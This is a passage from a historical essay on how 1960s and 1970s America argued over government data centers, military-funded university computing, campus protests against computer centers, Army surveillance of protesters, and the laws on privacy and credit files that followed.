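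Long held more hearings in March 1967, where Kaysen defended the plan, and in February 1968. Miller wrote in The Atlantic in November 1967 that a central computer "might become the heart of a government surveillance system". According to Gizmodo, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation raised some of the same concerns before a Senate subcommittee in 1968.

The bureau's officials meanwhile scaled back the plan. Bowman told the Joint Economic Committee in 1967 that the center would contain "no universe data", meaning no file that covered everyone, and that it could be placed inside an existing agency. In August Zwick assured the American Bar Association that the center would not collect data itself, have data on every individual and firm, or hold investigators' files. Late that year Bowman began drafting a bill, the Federal Statistical Service Center Act, which would have put the center in the Department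 of Commerce and given outside researchers only data without identifying details. He agreed that both the law and the machines should protect privacy but admitted he was unsure how. Nobody introduced the bill in Congress.

By the spring of 1968 Zwick was budget director. He wrote to Gallagher that the bureau would write a "specific, concrete plan" and show it to interested groups, and would have a proposal for Congress to consider only after that. Because of the bureau's other priorities, Zwick doubted that this would happen soon. Gallagher treated the letter as a postponement and was "frankly delighted".

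In August 1968 the House subcommittee recommended postponing the center until the technical requirements for protecting privacy had been fully explored. Its report, quoted in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, warned that freedom could not long survive in "a suffocating sense of surveillance". The subcommittee's conditions for any future center differed from what the bureau was offering.

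| | Dunn and Kaysen, 1965–66 | Budget Bureau, 1967–68 | House subcommittee, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | All large federal collections of social and economic data | Samples and summaries | Totals and averages that identify nobody |
| Place in government | Under a new director in the president's office | An existing agency or department | An independent commission |
| Start | As soon as possible | After a detailed plan and consultation | After full study of privacy protection |

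The bureau and the subcommittee were further apart on records than it looks, because a center that held only totals could not have linked data from different agencies. The bureau had also moved away from the subcommittee's position on where the center should sit in government. Officials saw putting it in an existing agency as a compromise, while the subcommittee wanted a commission outside the existing agencies.

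Delay helped the opponents because nobody had defined what would count as a full study. Baran had declined to promise a foolproof system, so a critic could always ask for more research. By accepting the condition, the Budget Bureau took on the burden of proof, and Gallagher no longer needed to win a vote. Then the officials who cared about the plan left. Schultze was gone by January 1968, Zwick lost his post when Richard Nixon became president a year later, and Bowman retired in 1969. By 1970 the bureau had become the Office of Management and Budget, and its staff were no longer working on a data center.

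### The sponsors' surprise

Dunn and Kaysen admitted that they had foreseen little of the controversy. In 1967 Dunn called his scant discussion of privacy "a gigantic oversight", explaining that he had written for statisticians, who took the protection of individuals for granted. Kaysen wrote the same year that his group had volunteered for a "totally unglamorous task" and had not expected controversy. He privately told Zwick that Gallagher's criticisms were "really pretty annoying". Looking back in 1974, Dunn compared himself to an innocent professor in a Chaplin film, "bumbling along from one incident to the next". He still thought that people had exaggerated the threat to privacy, but by then he called privacy a legitimate issue.

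The sponsors had some reason to expect indifference to their plan. Yorsz traces a series of official studies of federal statistics back to 1844, most of which recommended more centralization and had little effect. In 1942 Congress had given the budget office the power to make agencies share their information with one another. The sponsors saw their plan as the next routine proposal in this series, with a computer to make the work faster.

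### Other explanations for the failure

The history of similar plans also makes it harder to credit the opposition with stopping the center. Earlier plans to centralize federal statistics had failed without a privacy campaign against them. Later ones failed too, under Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton. A reorganization as large as the one Kaysen proposed would probably have failed even without the privacy campaign.

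Rivalry between agencies helped stop the center. Morris Hansen, the chief statistician at the Census Bureau, opposed a large data center before the House hearings began. He argued that matching files person by person was expensive and difficult even when the formats agreed. Ruggles thought Hansen was also protecting the Census Bureau's standing, and partly for that reason persuaded Schultze to appoint Kaysen's group. In its report, the group then proposed making the center the Census Bureau's equal. In November 1966, officials assembled at the president's request to consider the idea could not agree on where to put the center.

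The Census Bureau did little to support the plan. In October 1965, eight months before Dunn testified, its director, Ross Eckler, advised the Budget Bureau that a general-purpose system would need much more research before it was practical. When senators asked him in 1967 whether he favored the center, Eckler replied that he should not have an opinion on the matter. The Census Bureau already matched some files for its own purposes, but it told its economic advisers that matching most government records would not be possible and that matching the others would be very costly.

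Doubts from the agency with the most experience are good evidence that the technology was not ready. But this explains a slow start better than it explains abandoning the plan, because computers improved every year while the plan shrank.

Cost probably mattered less. Dunn's rough estimates were $2 million a year for a reference service, a total of $3 million to $3.5 million for the archive, and about $10 million a year for services to users once the center was well established. The government's estimated spending on its main statistical programs in 1971 was $221 million. Gallagher complained that nobody had properly examined whether the center would be worth its cost, but neither Yorsz nor Kraus cites an official who gave up on it because of the expense. The Vietnam War may have hurt the plan more by taking up people's attention. Yorsz reports that by late 1967 the war had demoralized the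 federal bureaucracy, and that the Budget Bureau had little enthusiasm for answering Congress.

Nixon's election came too late to explain the retreat. The bureau had limited itself to samples and summaries 21 months before the election, and Zwick had postponed the plan by the spring of 1968. The new administration disliked centralization, which made a revival unlikely, but in August 1970 Nixon appointed a commission to study the problems that had prompted the proposal. The commission did not recommend any reorganization.

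The two fullest histories differ on when the plan for the center failed. Yorsz, who relied largely on interviews with eight participants, says it failed in the autumn of 1966. Kraus worked from the Budget Bureau's own files, which show a good deal of activity after that. In July 1967 the bureau set up a task force to pick the hundred most important statistical series, and in August Schultze ordered a detailed technical plan. That month he also advised against merging the Census Bureau with the Bureau of Labor Statistics because the merger would be "a good means of killing the data center," so he evidently did not think the plan had already failed. The files are also a better guide to Bowman. Yorsz, who did not interview him, portrays him as having no real interest in the center, but in 1967 Bowman was defending it in public and drafting its bill.

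The files show that the bureau's concessions on samples, safeguards and timing all came after the House hearings, and that Schultze and Zwick made some of them to Gallagher directly. The files cannot show what the bureau would have done if nobody had objected. The bureau had Dunn's report for six months before the first hearing and did not act on it, although collecting the 9,000 tapes would have been cheap and probably needed no new law. Kraus quotes no memo in which an official decides to end the plan, but officials seldom write down why something did not happen, and *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) calls the center a "non-event".

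The opposition probably stopped the modest center that the Budget Bureau was still planning in 1967. Agency rivalry might have slowed it, but the officials in charge still wanted it, and they repeatedly tried and failed to answer the privacy objection. These officials' weak position inside the government also helps explain how a three-member subcommittee had so much effect when it could not forbid anything by itself.

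### The 1970 census and smaller data banks

Members of Congress also turned against the census, though only a few years earlier some had wanted to hold one every five years to get more data. In June 1967 Betts introduced a bill to limit the compulsory questions to seven: name and address, relationship to the head of the household, sex, date of birth, race or color, marital status, and visitors in the home at the time. Answers to any other question would be voluntary. Members introduced 44 such bills in the Congress of 1967 and 1968, and 70 in the next. None became law. In September 1969 the House passed a bill that would have given Congress the final say over census questions and ended the penalties for refusing to answer, but the Senate took no action on it.

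Gallagher did not support Betts's bill. He thought voluntary answers would make the census as unreliable as an opinion poll, and that what happened to the information after it was collected mattered more. The bill also would have done little about the danger raised in his own hearings, since a shorter census form would have left the tax and Social Security records as they were.

The secretary of commerce, Maurice Stans, responded by promising to send proposed questions to Congress two years before each census, to appoint more members of the public to the census advisory committees, and to set up a commission that would consider a voluntary census. Congress wrote the two-year rule into law in 1976. The rule lets members of Congress object to the questions but does not limit what agencies do with the answers.

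Meanwhile, Gallagher also opposed smaller data banks, including one at the United Planning Organization, an antipoverty agency in Washington (*Gallagher Again on Privacy Issue*, Communications of the ACM, 1968). The federal health and welfare department had apparently made the data bank a condition of the agency's funding, and Gallagher promised to investigate whether federal money was paying for similar systems elsewhere. In January 1970 he told the House that his subcommittee had stopped the national center, but that "many slightly less ambitious versions have been proposed and implemented".

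## Antiwar protest against military computing on campus

Military research on university computers was easier to move than the Budget Bureau's data center, which could not go elsewhere once Congress had turned against it. Each military project had a funder, usually a Defense Department agency, and a host university that supplied the building, the researchers and a respected name. Larson (2023), in *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968–1971*, puts the Pentagon's support for university research at $279 million in 1969.

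Students had almost no influence over the funder, and most were too young to vote, but they could put pressure on the university. In March 1970, about 4,500 people marched to the university president's house at the University of Illinois. Google's employees had similar influence over their company in 2018, when they objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. A university could refuse a military project its space, its staff or the use of its name, but the funder could then look for another university, a company or a government laboratory. A successful protest was therefore likely to move a project elsewhere unless the project depended on something that only that university had.

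### ILLIAC IV

ILLIAC IV was the fourth in a line of computers that the University of Illinois began in 1952. Daniel Slotnick, the professor who conceived it, wanted a machine that could perform a billion operations a second. Ordinary computers worked through a problem one step at a time, and the speed at which signals travel through wire was beginning to limit how fast they could run. Slotnick planned to have 256 processors work at once, in four groups of 64. Each group's control unit would broadcast one instruction, such as "divide", and every processor in the group would carry it out on the numbers in its own memory.

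Hord (1982), in *The ILLIAC IV*, uses company shares to explain the advantage of multiple processors. Extra processors do not help to find one company's ratio of share price to earnings, because that is a single division. They do help to find the average ratio for the whole New York Stock Exchange, because each processor can take a different company. Many scientific problems can be split up this way, including models of the climate and of air flowing over a wing. So can some military problems, such as analyzing defenses against ballistic missiles.

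The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the machine through an Air Force center. The university managed much of the project, and the Burroughs Corporation built the computer in Paoli, Pennsylvania. When the university's trustees signed the contract in February 1966, the estimated cost was just over $8 million. By January 1970 it was more than $24 million, although the designers had cut the number of processors to 64 to save money. The estimate eventually reached $31 million, which made each processor about fifteen times as expensive as first estimated.

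On January 6, 1970, the student newspaper ran the headline "Department of Defense to employ UI computer for nuclear weaponry". The Defense Department was to get about two-thirds of the machine's running time and the university the rest, according to *Flash Point*, an account by Metz, a former student protester. A faculty group demanded that the university cancel the project. A day later the Radical Union, a student group, made the same demand and also called for an end to officer training on campus. The chancellor, Jack Peltason, held a teach-in on the computer.

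ILLIAC IV was one of many grievances. Students rioted for three days in March over recruiters from General Electric, a large military contractor. At the end of April a policeman in neighboring Champaign shot and killed Edgar Hoults, a young Black man who worked as a guard at a campus bookstore. President Nixon then announced that American troops had entered Cambodia, and on May 4 National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. The next night a mass meeting in Illinois voted to strike and passed a resolution to cancel ILLIAC IV. One student complained in a letter to the newspaper that adding the computer issue to the strike would confuse people who had joined because of Cambodia and Kent State.

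By then the computer's opponents had stopped objecting to its presence on campus and instead wanted to prevent particular military uses that the Defense Department might make of it. On Saturday, May 9, thousands attended a rally that the organizers called "Illiaction". A long line of students then set off for the building that the university was putting up for the machine, but they never reached it. Some threw rocks at windows, others sat down in an intersection, and the police arrested eight. That evening state troopers surrounded the main quadrangle and arrested more than 100 people, apparently at random.

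The university did not give way and kept preparing to receive the computer. ARPA withdrew instead and sent the machine to the Ames Research Center, a NASA laboratory near San Francisco. Sources disagree about when. The Computer History Museum's *Parallel Processing* and Hord both give 1971, but the same chapter of Hord's book reprints a 1976 magazine article by Howard Falk that puts the delivery in the spring of 1972. Falk's date is better, because his article quotes the officials who ran the project and ties a cost estimate to the delivery in April 1972. Physics Today also reports the machine in use at Ames from 1972.

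The earlier date is probably when ARPA chose Ames as the site. According to Brennek's research notes, *ILLIAC IV at NASA Ames Research Center, 1972-1981*, which draw on NASA's history of the center, ARPA made that choice in January 1971. That year, ARPA and NASA set up a joint institute to run the machine. Burroughs shipped ILLIAC IV to California from Pennsylvania, so it was never in Illinois.

The protests' role in the move is harder to establish. University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* attributes the move to them, as does the museum. Cost seems a weak explanation, because most of the overspending was on components and at Burroughs, and a new host in California would not make the machine cheaper to build. The overruns did hurt the university's reputation as a manager. Lawrence Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, told Falk that the choice was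 mainly about who could best operate the machine, and that a university was generally not the right organization.

Roberts gave another reason in the same interview, saying that university people might be "unwilling to look at some kinds of problems; maybe the classified ones". This worry about security is hard to separate from the protests, since students and faculty had spent the spring demanding that the university refuse such work. Falk also reports that people in government were increasingly determined to keep the machine in a protected place away from any campus. In August 1970, a bomb at the University of Wisconsin had killed a researcher. The protests were probably the main reason that ARPA changed hosts, and the overruns made Illinois easier to give up.

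ARPA also needed another site for the computer. According to Brennek, Ames director Hans Mark heard from the physicist Edward Teller that it was available and sent two colleagues to ask for it. They promised to get it working and to find uses for it in the study of airflow.

Ames engineers found thousands of manufacturing faults, and the computer became fully operational only in November 1975. Its first major job, an experiment for the Defense Department, ended successfully in September 1976. A special link let users process classified data. NASA's own airflow work used about a fifth of the machine's time, and a mixed and often anonymous group of users used the rest. Ames shut it down in September 1981.

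The protesters of January 1970 had wanted the project canceled, and those of May had wanted to prevent its military uses. Neither group succeeded, and Illinois lost the one-third of the machine's time that it had expected to use for its own research.

### The Cambridge Project

Harvard's dispute was over whether to lend its name to the Cambridge Project, which was already under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project followed a Pentagon failure in social science. In 1964 the Army had started Project Camelot, a study of how to predict and prevent revolutions, with a focus on Latin America. Left-wing and university groups in Chile attacked it as espionage, and the secretary of defense canceled it in mid-1965.

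ARPA's behavioral science office then needed a large project that would impress skeptical officials without sending researchers abroad. According to *The Cambridge Project*, Bruck's 1969 article in Harvard's student newspaper, MIT had a large IBM computer that was about to fall idle. Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist, and J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist who had worked at ARPA, proposed developing new methods for social science. Researchers would use time-sharing terminals to build models, run statistics and search texts for themes, and could base each question on the answer to the last. The plan called for about $7.6 million over five years, and ARPA made a first grant of $1.51 million in June 1969.

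Critics found plenty to quote in the proposal, which runs to about 82 pages. It lists data that the project might use, including interviews with Viet Cong, figures on armaments, and information on youth movements, mass unrest and peasants' attitudes. Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student organization, predicted that the Pentagon would use the system to work out how many riot police it would take to put down a ghetto rebellion. The suspicion had some basis, since Army intelligence was then keeping files on American protesters.

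The prediction was wrong about the details, however. Two years later, Lennihan found in *Social Science for Social Control?* that the project had taken up almost none of the studies named in the proposal. Some had already ended, and some researchers did not want Pentagon money. Lennihan thought the general methods were more useful to the Defense Department anyway. A program that finds themes in a historian's documents could do the same for the Central Intelligence Agency, which had more raw reports than its staff could read.

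Defenders of the project mainly pointed to its openness. It would accept no classified work, and any competent researcher could obtain its methods and data. Pool compared the methods to averaging, which a protester can use as easily as an official. Karl Deutsch, a professor of government at Harvard, argued that the ignorance of the American, Soviet and Chinese governments was more dangerous to the world than anything they might learn. Deutsch and others would have preferred money from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, but it had none to give them.

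Hayward Alker, an MIT political scientist who helped draft the proposal, thought the promise of equal access meant little. Only organizations with computers, money and trained staff could use the methods, and Alker asked how the Black Panthers or poor countries would pay. His objection was strong while large computers were so expensive to rent and weakened as prices fell, but by then the Pentagon had had the methods for years.

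Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, worried instead that professors who took the Defense Department's money would be less willing to criticize it. Bruck cared less about where the money came from than about how the government would use the results, and doubted that officials who knew more would behave better. Much of the argument was a value challenge, in the terms used earlier, so a promise to publish everything could not satisfy people who thought the Pentagon should not have better social science at all.

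Harvard almost joined the Cambridge Project without a faculty debate. A faculty subcommittee voted 5 to 3 in favor. The majority argued that Harvard people would take part whatever happened, so the university should share control with MIT. The Committee on Research Policy agreed by 11 to 8. Magalif reports in *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project* that the subcommittee's chairman, Harvey Brooks, presented the decision "for the information of the Faculty, not for action." Several professors protested, and President Nathan Pusey agreed to wait until the faculty had discussed it in January 1970. The faculty eventually voted to keep Harvard out as an institution but let individual professors take part.

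By the spring, 42 Harvard social scientists had received $434,728 from the project, a third of its allotment of $1.3 million for the year, according to The Harvard Crimson. Lennihan found that after two years and $4 million, Harvard was "as deeply involved as if the Faculty hadn't rejected the proposal". The only difference was that Harvard's president could not appoint members to two advisory committees, which Lennihan considered ineffectual. One member of the project's policy committee said the arrangement made people comfortable because professors "don't have to come in contact with anyone in uniform."

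The vote failed to limit the project because ARPA mainly needed the professors. Harvard's prestige would have helped ARPA sell the project inside the Pentagon, but the work could go on without it. To keep its professors out, the university would have had to forbid them to accept unclassified grants, which Magalif reports the faculty did not want to do. Many of the critics were professors and valued the freedom to accept such grants. After the vote the project kept a low profile, and most people at Harvard who remembered it did not know it still existed.

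### The Mansfield Amendment

While Harvard was arguing, Congress tried to limit military funding of research by law. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, sponsored a section of the military procurement act that Nixon signed on November 19, 1969. It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function," as the Crimson quoted it. On a strict reading, the Pentagon could still pay for a better missile guidance program, but a general study of how to write programs would need a civilian funder.

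Defenders of the Cambridge Project at Harvard called it basic research so that professors would accept it, but the amendment required the Pentagon to stop funding basic research. John Womack, a historian who had voted against the project on the subcommittee, warned that joining might amount to "collusion" in getting around the law. The Defense Department told Congress that the project was potentially related to personnel management, a military function, but almost any study of human behavior could be justified that way.

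Congress soon softened the wording. The next year's act, Public Law 91-441 of October 1970, required only that a project have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a potential relationship to a military function. This let the department judge whether the projects it wanted to fund qualified.

The amendment's effect on computing research is difficult to measure. Its strict wording did not stop the Cambridge Project, which still received about $1.5 million a year two years after the amendment passed. Other researchers may have lost grants or never applied, and there are few records of proposals that were never written. The law did change how officials justified their spending. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the department would support only work with a "clearly documented" relationship to military operations.

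Hord's book describes this pressure on funding agencies as part of the background to the trouble in Illinois. A law intended to reduce the military's influence in universities may therefore have made some campus projects look more military, just as students were most likely to object. The law also had a practical weakness, because the National Science Foundation did not have the money to take over the basic research that Congress had told the Pentagon to leave to others.

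### Occupied and attacked computer centers

Between 1968 and 1971 there were at least 27 occupations of, or attacks on, computer centers at North American universities. Larson counts ten attempts to destroy equipment and seventeen occupations or forced shutdowns. Some students objected to military research. At the State University of New York at Stony Brook, they occupied the computer center after learning of a proposed $400,000 Defense Department contract for "Computer Aids to Decision Making". In many other cases the students' demands had nothing to do with computers. The demands suggest motives other than hatred of machines, which was a common explanation at the time. One reporter called the occupiers in Montreal the first Luddites of the electronic age, after the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s.

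| University | What the occupiers wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara (1968) and Pittsburgh (1969) | Fairer treatment of Black students | They left within 12 hours; both universities agreed to create Black studies programs |
| Sir George Williams, Montreal, 1969 | A fair hearing for complaints that a professor marked Black students down | A police raid after two weeks, a fire, and about $2 million in damage |
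| New York University, May 1970 | $100,000 in bail for jailed Black Panthers | The university did not pay; the students left after two days |
| Salem State College, Massachusetts, 1970 | 41 changes, from day care to military recruitment | A college referendum, then a day care center and other reforms |

In these cases protesters held the computer as leverage. The students in Montreal had planned to occupy administrative offices, but they changed their minds when a student newspaper published the minutes of a meeting at which administrators had worried about the safety of the computer center. Until the police came, the occupiers protected the computer, checking the temperature and humidity of the room and making visitors sign in.

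The computer at New York University's Courant Institute, a mathematics center, belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which played a large part in the nuclear weapons program. Newspapers attributed the occupation to anger about Vietnam and Kent State, but a flyer handed out at the time mainly criticized the university's admissions, hospital work and property holdings in poor neighborhoods. It also described the bail money as a first step toward reparations. The occupiers left a fire bomb, which two mathematicians put out before it damaged the computer.

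Larson, who is sympathetic to the occupiers, concludes that the tactic often worked. It worked best for demands that a university could meet from its own budget, such as a new department or a day care center. No university could end the war, and one that gave up a military contract could not prevent the Pentagon from taking it elsewhere. The occupations also came amid many other protests, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to each concession.

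The wider public was hostile to campus protest by this time. Larson cites a June 1970 Gallup poll in which Americans regarded it as the country's biggest problem. The poll came a month after the Kent State shootings, when more than half of American campuses had seen some significant protest. It did not measure opinion about computers. Black leaders were divided. Roy Wilkins, head of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, said that Black students were wasting their time "capturing computers before they learn basic algebra."

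The deadliest attack came at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. The Army Mathematics Research Center there had nine permanent staff and received $1.3 million a year from the Army, according to Science for the People's *Calculus for Conquest* (1973), a report by scientists who campaigned against the center. Its contract called for mathematics that might be useful to the Army. Opponents used public documents to work out what the center did. In the fall of 1969 the student association held hearings on it, until the director, J. Barkley Rosser, stopped the staff from taking part. The university ignored protesters' repeated demands to remove the center from campus.

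Before dawn on August 24, 1970, four young men set off a bomb outside the building. It killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist with three small children, who was working late in the basement on an experiment unrelated to the Army. He also opposed the war. On Wisconsin's *The Blast That Changed Everything* reports that the explosion injured four other people and damaged 26 buildings, but largely missed the mathematics center.

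Nearly 1,000 faculty members signed a statement against intimidation and violence. Enrollment dropped 3.3 percent that fall. Science for the People says that large protests died away and action against the center stopped, while the university blamed the whole antiwar movement for the bombing. Several former students told On Wisconsin, the alumni magazine, that the movement had lost its moral standing because of the bombing, but one pointed out that more people demonstrated in Madison in 1972 than in the protests over Cambodia before the bombing.

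The center survived, but it dropped "Army" from its name and moved to the top floor of another building, still as part of the university. In 1971 it asked the National Science Foundation to fund the same work, and the foundation turned it down for lack of money. When Science for the People picketed two of the center's conferences in 1972, its members found that many of the invited scientists had not known the Army was paying.

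By then the group had dropped the demand to move the center off campus. It had decided that many students and professors had supported the move because they wanted a clean university, and had cared little whether it would hinder the Army. The group now wanted the center to stay, open its research and accounts to the public, and work on problems such as city transport. In March 1973 the Army was still funding the center.

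## From Army files on protesters to the Privacy Act

Public documents showed roughly what the staff of the Army's mathematics center in Wisconsin did, but they did not reveal that Army intelligence was keeping files on protesters. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army Intelligence School, wrote in the Washington Monthly that the Army was collecting reports on political events across the country and storing them on a computer at Fort Holabird, Maryland. Critics of the National Data Center, who had been able to argue only from what a government with computers might do to its opponents, could now cite an actual case. In December 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act to regulate the government's files on individuals.

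### What the Army collected

Pyle recalls in an American RadioWorks interview, *Chris Pyle*, that he learned of the program in March 1968 while teaching a class on "CONUS Intelligence and Spot reports". CONUS was the Army's acronym for the continental United States, and a spot report was a six-paragraph account of an incident. According to Common Dreams (2020), he noticed a stack of punch cards about people who had mostly only gone to college talks, church meetings and similar gatherings. The New York Times turned down his article, but the Washington Monthly printed it, and 41 newspapers then carried it too.

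The Army started the program in 1965 to prepare for riots and expanded it after the 1967 riots. It needed some information, since a president could order troops into a city when the police lost control, as Lyndon Johnson did in Detroit. But the program soon went far beyond riots. History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past* cites Pyle's figure of more than 1,500 plainclothes agents in 300 offices watching the antiwar and civil rights movements.

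The best description of the files is the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), a staff study of the Army's printouts. Analysts at Fort Holabird had published six volumes of "mug books", and the five the staff saw covered nearly 1,000 people, giving each person's photograph, address, arrest record and affiliations. A printout from another Holabird file covered almost 4,000 people. A computer at Fort Hood, Texas, held data on about 2,050 organizations, and the Fourth Army, also in Texas, had the equivalent of 100,000 file cards on "personalities of interest". The groups ranged from Unitarian congregations to the Weathermen, a violent offshoot of Students for a Democratic Society. Some entries described people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives.

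The Harvard Crimson's *the surveillance scene everyone must know* (1970), which summarized Pyle's articles, put the total at millions of Americans. Later accounts usually give about 100,000, which fits the printouts better.

In 1966 a writer in the Chicago Sentinel imagined officials pushing a button to get a list of all pacifists. The Army came close, entering people into at least four computers by their political beliefs, memberships or place of residence. It did this without a National Data Center. Nearly every major Army unit in the country had built its own files, and no one, civilian or military, controlled them all. The economists could also fairly say that they had never meant to collect intelligence records like these. The Army's files confirmed the critics' view of what officials would do with computers, but weakened the argument that the danger lay in putting everything in one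 place.

Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the subcommittee, did not think the officers had acted out of malice. In his preface to the staff study, he wrote that they had treated demonstrators as they would treat insurgents abroad. Pentagon civilians had given vague orders, each level of command had added to the orders it received, and secrecy had kept anyone from checking the result.

### How Ervin proved it

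Pyle's article might easily have led to nothing. *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974) is an insider's account by Lawrence Baskir, the subcommittee's chief counsel. When members of Congress wrote to the Army, its general counsel, Robert Jordan, sent them all the same long, plausible reply, which satisfied most of them. But Ervin had asked sixteen specific questions, and Jordan had answered none in detail. Ervin's staff had also been talking to Pyle and could see what the letter left out. Two days after it arrived, Ervin thanked the Army for its "interim reply", implying that he expected a fuller one.

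In July 1970 Pyle published a second article rebutting the Army's denials. The Army had admitted, for example, to publishing a list of people active in disturbances, but had not mentioned that the list also described people who had never taken part in one. Jordan had been told that certain computers did not exist and had passed that assurance on to Congress, but he later found them during an inspection.

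By the fall, interest was fading, and Ervin canceled his planned hearings because he was too busy on the Senate floor. On December 1, NBC broadcast a documentary on the program. John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant, saw it and wrote to the network and to the politicians who had appeared in it. He said his unit had watched about 800 people in Illinois, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III, Representative Abner Mikva and a former governor, Otto Kerner. Ervin reported this to the Senate on December 16. Soon, after a three-day check in which the Army questioned only the unit's commander and its senior civilian, the secretary of the Army denied that the three men had ever been subjects of political surveillance.

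The hearings opened in February 1971. O'Brien held up well under hostile questions, and other former agents described what they had done. Assistant Secretary Robert Froehlke, the Defense Department's witness, spent the morning reading a 50-page statement, and most of the reporters had left by the afternoon. But in the statement he admitted that the Army had found a file on Stevenson after all. By Baskir's account, the subcommittee had the advantage from then on. It probably also mattered that members of Congress were now among the proven targets, whereas in 1966 they had been able to speak only for worried constituents.

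Ervin got the printouts from William Rehnquist, then an assistant attorney general. Rehnquist mentioned at the hearings that he had copies and, when Ervin asked for them, handed over a stack more than four feet high. The Defense Department, however, refused to let its intelligence generals testify and kept the staff study classified for over a year. After Ervin threatened a resolution by which the Senate would declare the material unclassified, a department lawyer read the study in an hour and a quarter and cleared it.

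Ervin also wanted to make military surveillance of civilian politics a crime. At hearings on his bill in April 1974, a Defense Department official objected that it might infringe First Amendment rights. Baskir reads the testimony as referring to the military's rights. Congress did not pass the bill.

### Laird v. Tatum

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days of Pyle's first article, on behalf of people and groups the Army had watched. The suit was named for the lead plaintiff, Arlo Tatum, and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird. The plaintiffs asked a federal court to stop the surveillance and supervise the destruction of the files. The trial judge dismissed the case without hearing their witnesses, and the transcript is less than five pages long.

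The dispute was then about whether the program had harmed the plaintiffs. None of them could show that they had lost a job or a benefit, or that the Army had published anything about them. They said that the program discouraged, or "chilled", political speech. In April 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was enough for a trial. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, generally considered a conservative, wrote that an improper system of military surveillance was itself a present injury to First Amendment rights.

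On June 26, 1972, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 5 to 4. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people who feel deterred by the mere existence of a program have no standing, the legal right to bring the case, unless they can show a specific harm that has happened or threatens to happen. The Court did not rule on whether the surveillance was constitutional.

The majority had a serious concern that if disapproval of a program were enough to sue, anyone could ask judges to supervise the daily work of the executive branch. But the rule works badly for secret files, because people who lose a job over an entry in one seldom find out why. Baskir adds that the majority relied heavily on the government's version of disputed facts that no court had tried. Rehnquist, who had joined the Court in January, declined to disqualify himself and voted with the majority. Without his vote, the Court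 would have tied, leaving Wilkey's decision in place.

### The order to destroy the files

The Army began destroying its files in 1970. Its general counsel explained the decision to the subcommittee: "It was a waste of paper. We said, 'Burn 'em.'" Ervin agreed that the reports had no military value, since a commander could not use them to predict a riot, but he considered them dangerous because an employer or a policeman could still use them against the people they named.

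The lawsuit saved some of the evidence from destruction, because the Justice Department had promised the court one copy of each printout. In April 1971 an Army computer specialist could not explain the codes in the Holabird files, and the Army said that the instruction books no longer existed. The Defense Department delivered the books to the subcommittee in January 1972. Ervin wrote that year that many of the records "undoubtedly have been hidden away".

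On June 2, 1975, NBC correspondent Ford Rowan reported that the military had used a new computer network, the ARPANET, to share surveillance data with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had paid for ILLIAC IV, had built the network to connect research computers, and the network later grew into the internet. Rowan said that the CIA had the Army's information on thousands of protesters, some of it stored on CIA computers (quoted in Levine, 2021, *Surveillance Valley*). He did not know who had ordered the copying.

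The story depended on unnamed sources, and experts disputed part of it. Michigan Daily's *Computer expert says network couldn't store secret records* (1975) gives the main technical objection in its headline. The network did not store records, but it carried them between computers that could, so copies could still have reached the CIA this way. R Street Institute's *Washington Monthly was warning about domestic digital surveillance…40 years ago* quotes an article from that December about civil libertarians who feared a connection between the ARPANET and the police and intelligence agencies.

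Whether or not Rowan had every detail right, he had identified a problem with any order to destroy computer files. Burning a paper dossier usually gets rid of it, but several agencies may hold copies of a tape or transmitted file, and the official who orders its destruction may not know about them.

### Credit files and the five principles

Congress's first law on data banks, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, dealt with private companies. Gallagher's subcommittee had held hearings on credit bureaus in March 1968 and on the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta that May. *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), the House Committee on Government Operations' report on its privacy bill, traces the 1970 law to the abuses those hearings uncovered.

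The act lets a bureau supply a report only for certain purposes, such as credit, insurance and hiring. A lender who turns someone down because of a report must name the bureau, and the applicant can then learn the substance of the file and dispute mistakes. Bureaus must drop most unfavorable entries after seven years. In return, the law shields them from most libel suits over what they disclose. The act does not stop a company from building a file on anyone. Congress may have regulated credit reporting first partly because the people it harmed could show what they had lost. Someone denied a loan because of another person's unpaid bill had the kind of injury that the plaintiffs in Laird v. Tatum lacked.

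Ervin meanwhile had his staff survey the government's own data banks. The survey took four years, and its results, published in 1974, listed 858 data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. Edward Long's subcommittee had counted more than three billion in 1967, but the files had almost certainly not shrunk. Agencies decided what to report and how to count it, and some stalled or withheld information, so the totals are a poor guide to growth. Based on the survey, Ervin's subcommittee wanted Congress to authorize each data bank by statute and to require agencies to get congressional approval before computerizing any files.

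A committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare took a different approach. Elliot Richardson, the secretary, had appointed it to study automated files on people, with Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, as chairman. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973. It proposed five principles, which soon became known as fair information practices:

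1. No organization may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what is in their records and how an organization uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct their records.
5. Organizations must make sure that their data are reliable for the intended use and take precautions against misuse.

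The committee wanted the principles to have the force of law, with criminal penalties and the right to sue, and to cover private organizations as well as the government.

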